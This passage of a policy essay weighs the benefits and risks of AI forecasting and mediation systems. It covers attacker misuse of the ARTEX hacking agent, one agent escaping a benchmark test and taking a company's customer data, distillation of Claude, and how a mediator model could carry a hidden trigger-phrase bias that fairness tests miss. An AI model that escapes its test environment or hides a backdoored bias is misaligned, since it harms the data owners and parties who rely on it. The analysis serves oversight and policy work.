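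Low cost also speeds the spread of these techniques to harmful uses. Check Point put the price of a large ARTEX campaign at a few hundred dollars. Because the scaffold accepts models from many companies, an attacker banned by one can switch to another by changing little more than the settings. However, Google finds that these tools, though fast, are noisy and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

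Withdrawing a security tool also deprives defenders of it. A researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from a benchmark test and took customer data from WorkOS, which provides software for developers. WorkOS fixed its security and then began using ARTEX to look for other weaknesses.

### What the record leaves out

All these cases are misuse that somebody detected. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and describes the cases in its 2026 report as notable and novel rather than typical. Guru and colleagues chose accounts they had enough detail about. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

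Careless attackers are probably over-represented in these reports, because competent groups do not leave their tools and plans exposed. Amazon learned of the university campaign from a Cairn control panel that anyone could open, AWS found the attack plans on a public server, and Google found a fully automated attack program on another. Many of the companies that publish these reports also sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to choose dramatic examples.

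Counts of installations have the opposite weakness, since they include people who did nothing wrong. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 publicly accessible ARTEX control panels in early November, about 650 of them in two blocks of identical machines. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, Check Point counted 1,608 but could not see those behind firewalls. Some panels belonged to legitimate testers, and only 155 of the machines Censys found were also running something else it classes as a threat.

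Harmful uses are also better documented in some domains than in others. Investigators can read the logs from a break-in and trace a fake account to its operator, but a government that used a forecasting system to choose the date of an attack would leave nothing for a security company to find.

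## Which components can be kept private and which are copied

ARTEX reached attackers within weeks because its author had put the whole program on GitHub. A system that a company runs on its own servers should be safer, because outsiders see only its answers. The added protection depends on how much of the system outsiders can rebuild, and some parts are much easier to rebuild than others.

### Rival and excludable goods

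Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) used both properties to explain how inventions drive economic growth. An hour on a computer chip is rival, but a prompt is not, because a thousand people can use the same prompt at once and it works equally well for all of them.

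Rivalry depends only on technology, but excludability depends on both technology and the law. Romer's example is the code of a computer program, which its owner can protect with encryption or through a law against copying. A good can be rival without being excludable. Two cars cannot use the same space in a shopping centre's car park at once, but the owner rarely keeps anyone out, because guarding the space would cost more than it is worth.

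Romer also separated skills from designs. A skill such as the ability to add is rival, because the person who has it can only be in one place, and teaching a second person takes as much work as teaching the first. A design may take thousands of hours to produce and almost no time to copy. Its owner can usually keep some of the benefit while the rest goes to others, which Romer called incomplete excludability.

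Private companies need some ability to stop others from copying a design before they will pay for the design work. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours designing a disk drive and then builds a $10 million factory. A competitor who copies the design needs the factory but not the 10,000 hours. If competition then pushes the price down to the cost of production, the first firm never recovers what it spent on the design. Many scaffolds avoid this problem because they take little work to build. Jeffrey Liang built the bot that won the Metaculus Cup in less than 150 hours, few enough for a hobbyist to give the work away. A treaty-monitoring tool that needs its own data and years of trials is more like the disk drive.

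In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly industrial secrets get out. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured the time before others cite a piece of work and found longer delays. The typical delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Both findings can be true because rivals can know about an invention well before they build on it and publish the results.

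Neither study covered AI, and software probably spreads faster because it can be copied without a factory. But even if a scaffold's details stayed secret for only a year, newer models would usually catch up before they got out. A good forecasting scaffold is perhaps two to nine months ahead of plain models. Secrecy is useful for longer if the builder keeps moving the scaffold to newer models, because the know-how keeps its value.

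### The parts of a system

A forecasting or mediation system has more parts than its model and prompts. Orchestration code is the scaffold without its prompts. A retrieval index is the store of documents the system searches. Tuned weights are the weights of a model that the builder has trained further. The speeds below are rough estimates, based on recorded cases where they exist.

| Component | How others get it | How fast | What protects it |
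|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Read them in published or leaked code, or write their own | Hours | Keeping them on the company's servers |
| Orchestration code | Download it, or rebuild it from a description | Hours to download, days to rebuild roughly | Servers, copyright |
| Retrieval index | Collect the same public pages | Days for current news; old pages may be gone | Saving dated copies early |
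| Licensed data | Buy the same licence | As fast as the owner will sell | Contracts, copyright |
| Tuned weights | Steal them, or train a model on the system's answers | Weeks to months | Security, checks on customers |
| Records of past questions and outcomes | Gather public questions, or write new ones from old news | Days to weeks; clients' own questions, perhaps never | Confidentiality |
| Computing budget | Buy it | At once, with money | Price |
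| Staff skill | Hire the people, or practise | Months | Pay, contracts |
| Users' trust | Build up a record of their own | Seasons or years | Good results that anyone can check |

Only the computing budget and staff skill are clearly rival in Romer's sense. A company cannot use the same hour of computing for two clients, but anyone with money can buy their own hour. Trust is the hardest part to copy, since a competitor with everything else would still have to earn it. Unfortunately, hackers and propagandists can do without trust more easily than any other part.

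### Code that leaks, and code that others rebuild

Claude Code runs on customers' own machines, so Anthropic has to send them the program. Companies that do this usually scramble the code so that it still runs but is hard to read. On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that can be used to recover the original code. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it exposed nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code.

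Within hours, people had copied all of Claude Code's leaked source code to several public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the package promptly, but by then users had made more than 40,000 copies, *Inside Claude Code* reports. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no sensitive customer data was exposed. It was the second such leak in about a year, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*.

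SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the leak showed how the agent was organised, used its tools and carried out its steps. The leak did not include the weights of the Claude models. VentureBeat thought that competitors had most to learn from the three-layer memory design, which is meant to stop the agent from getting confused in long sessions.

Competitors may have gained less from copying than the number of copies suggests, because Claude Code had no clear advantage over much simpler scaffolds in METR's tests or in Liu and Han's. A good memory design could still help people who work with the agent for hours, but neither set of tests measured that.

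OpenAI's Deep Research, released in early 2025, searches the web and writes long reports. It runs on OpenAI's servers and has had no comparable leak, but other engineers built a rough version almost immediately. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* explains that OpenAI had disclosed little about the scaffold, so staff at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gave themselves 24 hours to reproduce it and publish the code. According to The Decoder, their version scored 55% on GAIA, the benchmark of research questions, compared with 67% for OpenAI's product and 46% for Magentic-One, an earlier agent system from Microsoft.

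OpenAI had the advantage of a version of its o3 model trained specifically for web tasks, which Hugging Face's staff could not reproduce in a day. The staff also admitted that their agent handled web browsers poorly. Nobody ran the two scaffolds on the same model, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gap came from the training and how much from the scaffold.

Open versions of the trained part took longer to appear. Alibaba later released Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for this kind of work. Its developers say it is faster and cheaper than other agents that can do complex research (McConnon, *Deep research on a dime*). In November 2025, more than nine months after Hugging Face's copy, the research institute Ai2 published *DR Tulu*, a complete open recipe for training such models. Neither project was necessarily trying to copy OpenAI, so the dates are only a loose guide to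 how long copying the training would take.

### Bots that anyone can download

Many developers of forecasting bots publish their code. Panshul42, who won Metaculus's spring 2025 tournament, published the bot's code and prompts in full. The best open-source entry since then, nostreambot, came 9th in autumn 2025 and 11th of 173 in spring 2026. Its licence lets anyone copy and change it, and its developer borrowed a method for smoothing numeric forecasts from Panshul42's bot. GreeneiBot2, which won in spring 2026, is not open source, but its developer has publicly listed the search services it uses and the steps it follows.

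A hostile government could therefore start close to the top of the field for the price of the model calls, but it could not copy the judgement of the people who built the bots. One entrant finished 20th in autumn 2025 with a fairly simple bot, then added several well-known techniques, including pushing forecasts away from 50% and blending in the crowd's forecasts, without testing whether they improved this bot. The new version came about 63rd in the spring. Stricter error handling, which probably made it skip some questions, may also have lowered its rank.

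### Data that others lack

Two start-ups rely on private data, which may protect their advantage less than it seems to. Mantic's paywalled datasets belong to someone else, so a competitor or a foreign ministry can buy the same subscriptions unless Mantic has an exclusive contract. Preseen can keep any scores it gives news pundits private, but others can score the same pundits because their predictions are public.

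There is also little evidence so far that private data make forecasts better. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9 peer-score points per question, Preseen's best entry 18.3 and Mantic 16.0. The margins of error, roughly four or five points either way, are too large to tell the three apart. The Hindustan Times thought it unclear whether such extras give AIs their edge over people.

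Dated archives are harder to copy. A company can rerun its system on past questions as often as it likes and learn from the mistakes, but only if it has pages saved at the time, like those in Wang and colleagues' archive. A competitor that starts saving pages today can get last year's only from other people's archives.

Past questions are easier to obtain because Metaculus and the prediction markets publish thousands of them with their outcomes, and a model can write more from old news articles. One research group trained a small open model on questions written this way and found that it matched much larger commercial models.

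Clients can keep their own questions and records private. If a ministry asks a hundred questions about a neighbouring country and later records what happened, nobody else has that data. The same is true of a mediator's record of which proposals each side accepted. Such records might improve a mediation system but would be of little use for breaking into computers. Their owners would have good reasons not to share them, even with the company that builds the system.

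### Copying a system through its answers

A company that keeps its code, data and weights on its own servers still has to give its customers answers, and a competitor can train a model on those answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

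According to Anthropic, all three wanted Claude's multi-step reasoning, tool use and coding, the skills that scaffolds depend on. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which produces the ratings needed to train another model. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

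In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary heavy user might make, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to detect by checking accounts individually.

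Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, because Anthropic holds most of the records. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors and points out that distillation is widely used. Alibaba had not replied to their request for comment.

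There is some outside evidence, although it predates the campaigns. RTVI's *Китай тайно использует американский ИИ для обучения своих нейросетей*, a Russian-language article based on Washington Post reporting, describes a February 2025 study by researchers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences that found signs of distillation from American models in most of the Chinese models it examined. Under intensive testing, Alibaba's Qwen wrongly identified itself as Claude in nearly a third of cases. This suggests distillation, but a model can also pick up such answers from text on the public web.

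Blocking accounts has had limited success. Anthropic says it has blocked nearly 700,000 accounts used in China, but RTVI reports that users still get around the controls. The Post's reporters found professional subscriptions on sale for $12 instead of the official $100. A mediation service with 20 client governments would be much easier to protect than a public chatbot, because its operator would know every customer and notice if one suddenly asked thousands of questions.

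Distillation can also copy a system's scaffold. If a system searches, makes ten forecasts and averages them, a model trained on the results may learn to give something close to the average in a single call. It would still need its own search to find news published after its training. Price is also a barrier. Even DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, involved more than 150,000 exchanges. At the few dollars FutureSearch charges per forecast, that many answers would cost several hundred thousand dollars, considerably more than Liang spent building his own bot.

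### When the users are rivals

A buyer can judge a forecasting system without seeing how it works. Metaculus ranks open and closed bots on the same questions. Companies can also bet their own money on their forecasts. FutureSearch does this on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI disagrees with the price, and its initial $100,000 grew by 6% between June and early September 2026.

High average accuracy isn't enough for two governments in a dispute, because a system can be accurate on 300 test questions and still favour one side in their case. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, one fake article reversed many of the individual forecasts while barely changing overall accuracy. Someone who controls the system could do the same in a way that is harder to notice. A model can also write a plausible reason for a biased proposal, so the written explanations that reassure decision-makers don't rule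 out bias.

Each side will therefore want to inspect a mediator or treaty monitor before relying on it. But a rival that can inspect the whole system can also copy it, which makes it hard to limit misuse by keeping the system secret. The choice of base model involves the same conflict between inspection and control. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, so a mediator built on Claude would be a poor choice for a dispute between Washington and Beijing. Both sides could download and examine an open-weight model, but no vendor could then monitor its use or cut off users who misused it.

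### Opening part of the system

The parties may not need to see the whole system. Forethought's designs for confidential monitoring are still sketches, so arrangements that reveal only part of it have to be judged mainly on how they would work.

**Open code with restricted data.** The builder publishes the prompts, the list of sources and the rules for combining opinions, while each party's files stay private. In the Habermas Machine, for example, anyone could check the voting rule that picks the winning statement without seeing what the participants wrote. Both parties can also run their own copy of the software on the evidence they share and compare the results. They would have to run it several times, because a model's answers vary.

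Publishing a mediation scaffold gives up little advantage, because outsiders can quickly rebuild most of it anyway. It is also less useful to criminals than a security-testing scaffold. Publication still carries a risk, because an attacker with the code could test planted news stories on it until one worked. The parties to a mediation would also learn little from the code about the model it calls, and they would need some way to confirm that the published version is the one running.

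**Shared custody.** The builder encrypts the weights or the archive and divides the key so that no party can open them alone. Suppose the key is 7. A program picks a secret random step, say 4, and gives one government 11, the other 15 and an arbitrator 19. Any two of them can work out the step and count back to 7. One number alone is not enough, because a different step would lead to a different key. (Real versions use very large numbers and an extra piece of arithmetic so that a single share reveals nothing.)

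With three shares, a government that is about to break the treaty cannot shut the monitor down by withholding its own share. But the other government and the arbitrator could open the files without that government's consent. The method protects the weights only while they are encrypted. To use them, someone has to decrypt them on a computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to keep a copy. Nobody can recall a copy once it is out, as the Claude Code leak showed. Forethought's proposal to use hardware that both sides can check is meant to prevent such copying, but the hardware would need inspection.

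A third-party inspector whom both sides accept can examine the whole system and report only the conclusions. This exposes the components to far fewer people than publication does, although the inspector's staff will learn how the system works and may later work elsewhere. The inspector has to repeat the inspection whenever the builder changes the model, the prompts or the way the system manages its context. If the system calls a commercial model, the inspector also needs the model owner's cooperation.

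The case for an inspector is strongest for tuned weights. There is good reason to keep a model trained to predict which statements people will accept private, because it could help a propagandist. But a suspicious government most needs to check this part, because the training depends on whose ratings the builder collected. The inspector could do some checks without access to the weights, such as giving the system the same dispute twice, with the two governments' names and positions exchanged the second time, to see whether the proposals switch sides too. This would catch a general preference for one country, but it would probably miss a model trained to favour that country only when a particular phrase appears in the file.

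## The case for building coordination systems early, premise by premise

Inspectors and divided keys are useful only if somebody builds the systems they protect soon enough. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the case for starting now in their March 2025 Forethought paper on AI tools. They regard rapid AI progress as the greatest source of existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival or long-term future. They think some AI applications would help people see problems coming, agree on what to do and do it. General progress will eventually make most of these applications possible, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring one forward by decades.

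Their case rests on smaller gains. Markets take time to respond and leave gaps. If an application is fashionable and obviously profitable, an outside effort might speed it up by only weeks or months. If few customers want it or can picture it, the effort might save many months or even years. When AI is moving fast, models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability, so a small gain in time could let a protective ability arrive before the danger it protects against. They describe four ways to speed up an application: better data and tests, scaffolding, a larger share of computing power, and the removal of obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as a clumsy interface or a lack of trust. They think perhaps 30% of the people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on this.

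The part of the argument that concerns scaffolds needs five premises:

1. Systems beat the models inside them at coordination tasks.
2. The gain is specific to those tasks.
3. The gain lasts long enough to be useful.
4. Harmful uses do not gain as much, as fast.
5. Institutions adopt the tools in time.

Forethought does not set the argument out like this, and its other three methods could still work if scaffolds added nothing.

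### Is there a gain, and is it specific?

In forecasting, systems beat the models they are built on. AIA Forecaster beat o3 in its backtest, and the best scaffolded GPT-5 bots on Metaculus beat a simple bot running on the same model. For mediation, the best evidence is DeepMind's finding that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the Habermas Machine's statements. No published study compares a system with its base model in negotiation or treaty monitoring.

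A sceptic can argue that nearly all of a system's performance comes from the base model, as it did when o3 alone scored almost four times as high as the doctors in Microsoft's study. The usual reply is that a mediator needs information no plain model has, such as each side's confidential limits. A mediator does need that information, but a chatbot with the same files attached would have it too.

The question would take little effort to settle. Forethought suggests running an automated arbitrator alongside a real arbitration, where it gets the same evidence and reaches its own decision while the human ruling stands. If the organisers also gave the files to the base model with one careful prompt, they would learn how much the system adds to the base model as well as whether it agrees with the human arbitrator.

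The premise that the gain is specific to coordination is true of only some parts of these systems. It holds for an archive of past disputes, which helps a hacker very little, but not for web search and repeated attempts, which help hackers too. Nobody has measured how much of the total gain comes from the parts specific to coordination.

### Does it last?

Good forecasting scaffolds are perhaps two to nine months ahead of plain models, and Forethought does not expect much more than that. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that strong and lasting boosts will be hard to achieve. Commercial investment may swamp the effort, automation may make the same work trivial to repeat a year later, and a change of method may make the work useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

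Forethought still thinks a short boost is worthwhile if it comes at a crucial time or compounds. A short lead also weakens the argument for building early less than it seems to, because once plain models catch up, a negotiator still has the ability and no longer needs the scaffold.

But nobody knows when the crucial months will come. A scaffold that someone builds once and leaves alone is ahead for a few months after it is built, and a crisis is unlikely to come in that time. To be ahead whenever a crisis comes, the builder has to keep moving the scaffold to newer models, so funders should expect to pay for a service with permanent staff instead of a one-off project.

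### Which ability arrives first

An invented example shows how the remaining premises interact. Suppose plain models will be good enough for a coordination task in month 12 and for a harmful use in month 8. A scaffold brings coordination forward nine months, to month 3. (Nine months is Metaculus's estimate for forecasting, and probably a generous one.)

If similar techniques bring the harmful use forward by two months, to month 6, coordination arrives three months before it. If they bring it forward by six months, to month 2, coordination arrives one month after it. Coordination started four months behind, so to arrive first it has to gain over four months more than the harmful use does. If coordination gains nine months, it arrives first only if the harmful use gains less than five.

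In computer crime, the evidence suggests that the harmful gain is not small. Attackers were using ARTEX, the security-testing scaffold, within five weeks of its release, and in one experiment less than $36 of computing raised a hacking agent's performance by more than 40%.

A good reply is that attackers would have had their scaffolds whether or not anyone built a mediator, because they took them from security testers and from companies that sell coding tools. On that assumption, the harmful use arrives in month 2 either way. The protective ability follows ten months later without a coordination scaffold, and one month later with one. A one-month delay still fails by the standard of the example, but it is much better than a ten-month delay.

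The result is different if the coordination project itself speeds up the harm. Then the choice is between harm in month 8 with protection in month 12, and harm in month 2 with protection in month 3. Cutting exposure by three months doesn't justify bringing the harm forward by six. The order of arrival therefore matters less than how much of the harmful gain comes from the coordination project. That share is probably small for a mediation scaffold, since criminals already have better tools, but it could be large for a general toolkit that lets agents plan and work together.

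The example has so far assumed that people use a tool on the day it works. Institutions need time to approve a tool, buy it and learn to trust it, and this delay pushes coordination back:

| Time institutions take to adopt | Coordination in use | If harm arrives in month 6 | If harm arrives in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 3 | 3 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| 3 months | Month 6 | Level | 4 months behind |
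| 6 months | Month 9 | 3 months behind | 7 months behind |
| 12 months | Month 15 | 9 months behind | 13 months behind |

Even in the favourable case, a three-month delay cancels the lead, and few foreign ministries could approve and deploy a new AI system in three months. Attackers also face a delay, but for ARTEX it was only weeks.

In the table, cutting a month from the adoption delay gains as much time as another month of scaffold lead, and it gives attackers no benefit. A ministry can also do some of the adoption work before the tool is ready. If legal and security reviews take four of the six months, and the ministry can do them on an earlier, weaker version, the tool comes into use in month 5, one month before the harm.

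### What is known about adoption

Metaculus came to a similar view in 2026 after reviewing eleven of its own analyses and about 80 outside papers, posts and benchmarks. It judged that AI forecasters could still become more accurate, but that the bottleneck was now building a product that fits forecasts into people's work. Companies had tried internal prediction markets before and dropped them because of the technical cost, the difficulty of writing good questions, the social friction and the upkeep. AI should help with most of these. Metaculus has ideas for products, such as showing probabilities in planning documents and chat channels, but says nobody yet knows which will catch on. It also found no published test of an AI forecaster on an organisation's own questions with its own private data, which most institutions would want to see before buying.

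People who have tried to sell forecasts to decision-makers think the probability itself is often the wrong product. According to *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, people who build AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, keep finding that users do not know which issues to focus on and would prefer help choosing questions. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* lists other obstacles. Powerful people dislike having a public record of their mistakes, and a forecaster's good average does little to reassure someone making one large decision. Strategists also want to know whether they should do something, but a forecast only estimates whether something will happen. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* cites a paper in *Intelligence and National Security* that called decision-makers' lack of interest in probability estimates the most fundamental problem.

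This is all testimony from a small group of people who read one another's work, and it includes no counts. If it is right, a more accurate forecaster will not shorten the adoption delay, but a tool that explains its reasoning or turns a vague worry into answerable questions might.

Governments and international bodies do use some conflict-forecasting models. In The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, from May 2026, the examples are these:

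| System | Builder | Users |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence | UN agencies, the Dutch foreign ministry |
| VIEWS | Peace Research Institute Oslo | The UN Development Programme, the EU's diplomatic service |
| "Prediction hub" | University of the German Armed Forces, Munich | Will serve Germany's defence ministry |
| Integrated Strategic Forecasting | RAND, an American think-tank | Completed in February 2026; no users named |

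The two with named users, CAST and VIEWS, forecast violence from data on past conflicts and related indicators, so they are a different kind of tool from a scaffold around a general model. CAST forecasts organised violence up to six months ahead. In one success chosen by its makers, it correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará for July 2023. ACLED's chief data scientist says the best predictor of conflict is past conflict, so such a model probably helps least where a war would be the first in decades.

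When The Economist asked RAND's system about Iran, it estimated a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. That forecast used no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted its inputs and outputs, which is normally done for a government client. A ministry that insists on both will get its answer more slowly, which explains some of the adoption delay.

Even where an institution uses a tool, the tool may not affect what it decides. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold estimates that effective altruist donors, who try to give money where it does the most good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He points to visible results in other causes, such as hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria, but sees little sign that forecasts have improved decisions.

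The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work has informed some very important decisions but that most of the evidence is confidential. The institute shows the details to its funders. He declared his interest, and outsiders can check little of his answer. Another participant, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science studies and wants forecasting to succeed, thought that most organisations interested in forecasts would do nothing substantive with them. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* adds that effective altruist organisations rarely use structured forecasts in their own grantmaking. Since these organisations are forecasting's keenest supporters, a defence ministry is unlikely to adopt it sooner.

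Institutions can also adopt AI too carelessly. Monitor's *Umetna inteligenca skoraj sprožila vojno med ZDA in Kitajsko* (2026), an article in a Slovenian technology magazine, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in the spring, during the conflict with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed units were ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials checked the report's origin. Analysts at the special operations command had produced it with AI, which had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* gives the same outline, but both articles repeat someone else's reporting, which relies on unnamed sources.

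If the story is accurate, the check that stopped the operation was part of the delay that supporters of early adoption want to shorten. Running the reviews sooner would be better than skipping them.

### What to pay for

Forethought's appendix advises funders to prefer curated datasets to scaffolds tied to one model, because data stay useful when methods change. Funders can ask of every option how long the investment would last and how easily others could use it for harm. The answers below are rough judgements.

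| Investment | How long it lasts | How easily it serves harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold for one model | Months, unless someone keeps updating it | Easily, if its parts are general |
| Curated data | Years, with additions | Depends on the contents |
| Evaluation sets | Until models master or memorise them; indefinitely for questions about the future | Hardly at all directly, though they give developers a target |
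| Reserved computing | As long as the promise holds | Easily, since the same chips can run anything |
| Adoption work | Years | Hardly, unless someone feeds a trusted system false information |

Data vary most. Forethought suggests collecting examples of decision-makers' errors, which would help an adviser and, to some extent, anyone who wants to provoke such errors. Records of which compromises people accepted would improve a mediator, but they would also show how to word a message so that people agree with it.

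Evaluation sets are a good investment because developers try to improve whatever others measure. A respected test of negotiation could lead the large AI companies to improve their plain models at it, at their own expense, and later models would not make that gain obsolete. Fixed tests wear out, as FrontierMath's hardest tier did within fourteen months. Tests that ask about future events can be renewed with new questions, but writing enough good ones and settling them correctly is laborious. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the start-up FutureSearch that automates both jobs. According to the paper, earlier automated sets relied on recurring data such as weather and share prices, which limited the variety of the questions. There is no equivalent for mediation yet.

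Reserved computing is a promise by an AI company or a government to devote computing power to an application early. Forethought expects this to matter more as AI systems take over research, because the applications that get the computing will then improve fastest. Unlike a scaffold, the computing can go to whichever model is newest. But a company under commercial pressure can withdraw its promise.

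These differences suggest starting now on the tests, the data, and the reviews and trials inside institutions, because they take the longest and are durable. The scaffold should come last, built on the newest model when somebody is ready to use it. It will probably also take the least work, judging by how quickly Liang built his winning bot.

### Who pays for it now

Philanthropic money for forecasting has shrunk. The American funder Coefficient Giving offered about $8–10 million in its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, including tools that break a vague question into measurable ones. Applications closed in early February 2026. Later that month, the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would finance fewer projects than planned. The fund was closed as of 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes some forecasting grants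 through other programmes. One of the fund's aims was to promote the use of forecasts in high-stakes decisions, and the evidence suggests that this adoption work is missing.

More money now goes to AI agents that deal with one another. *Scaling Trust* describes a programme of nearly £50 million at ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. The programme funds open-source agents that can negotiate, reason about security and report in ways others can verify, and an "Arena" in which to test them. ARIA had planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to do so in early 2027. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* took applications until 8 August 2026 for grants of up to $1 million. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, manages the fund's operations.

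Smaller sums support people who are just starting. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks in 2025 to people building tools for coordination and better reasoning, and some of the projects are continuing. EA Funds has opened a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million, which lists forecasting as a supporting area and typically gives less than $150,000. Its managers expect a lot of new money from people made rich by AI, and think the shortage will be of organisations able to spend it well. If they are right, a small grant that gets a mediation group started now could matter more than a large one made two years from now.

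The agent programmes could help treaty monitoring, because an inspector and an inspected state also need to deal with each other securely. But buyers and sellers will be able to use the agents as easily as governments can, and because ARIA requires the tooling to be open source, criminals will be able to download it too.

### The case against speeding these tools up

The simplest objection is that customers will pay for the tools anyway. Világgazdaság's *Adnánk pénzt azért, hogy megjósoljuk a háborút?* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the Predictive War Index, which estimates the chance of war in a given country over the next twelve months for insurers, banks and investors. The risk-analysis company Verisk showed it to clients in late May. Verisk says the index could have predicted the Iran war, but that is easy to claim after the event.

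The reply is in the same article. The index exists to limit Wall Street's losses, and its subscribers are not the people in the path of a war or the politicians who might prevent it. Forethought expects commercial incentives to work for business negotiation but poorly for governments, and it expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than companies. Some of the tools need a lot of computing, so wealthy users may benefit first. The objection is therefore strong for forecasting, where start-ups, hedge funds and insurers are already spending, but weak for confidential treaty monitoring, where the costs come early and the benefits go to everyone.

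A more troubling objection is that better coordination also helps people with bad aims. Forethought worries about collusion, coups, and criminals who no longer need the trust and reputation that make people behave decently. Even a tool that finds weaknesses in a constitution can help someone exploit them. Forethought replies that the benefits are very large and that some designs, such as openly facilitating a meeting, are hard to abuse. It also argues that the technology is close to inevitable, so careful people should shape it first.

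The claim that these tools are inevitable weakens the rest of the case a little. If they are coming anyway, early work changes their arrival by months, and its main value is in changing their design. Forethought says it does not know which designs are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else. Until someone produces one, it makes sense to start with tools whose workings everyone can see and to move slowly on those that let a group coordinate in secret, though confidential tools also include the treaty monitor.

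The last objection is that building these tools early speeds up AI in general. Forethought thinks negotiation tools are too far from core AI research to matter much. They may attract investment by adding to the excitement about AI, but they may also draw talented people away from other AI work. Automated research tools are a harder case, and Forethought would weigh the benefit of having them early against the harm of faster progress. It also sees a safety advantage in agents built from scaffolds, because their steps are easier to read than those of a model trained end to end. That advantage is shrinking, as the harness behind Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 scores carries the model's reasoning forward in a form that ARC Prize cannot read.

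Coefficient Giving considered the same risk before it offered its grants and judged the net effect more likely to be positive, partly because the sums were modest and the projects focused on uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The sums are modest at $10 million, but they would not be if a third of the people who work on existential risk moved into building AI applications, as Forethought recommends, and the expected large amount of new money followed them.
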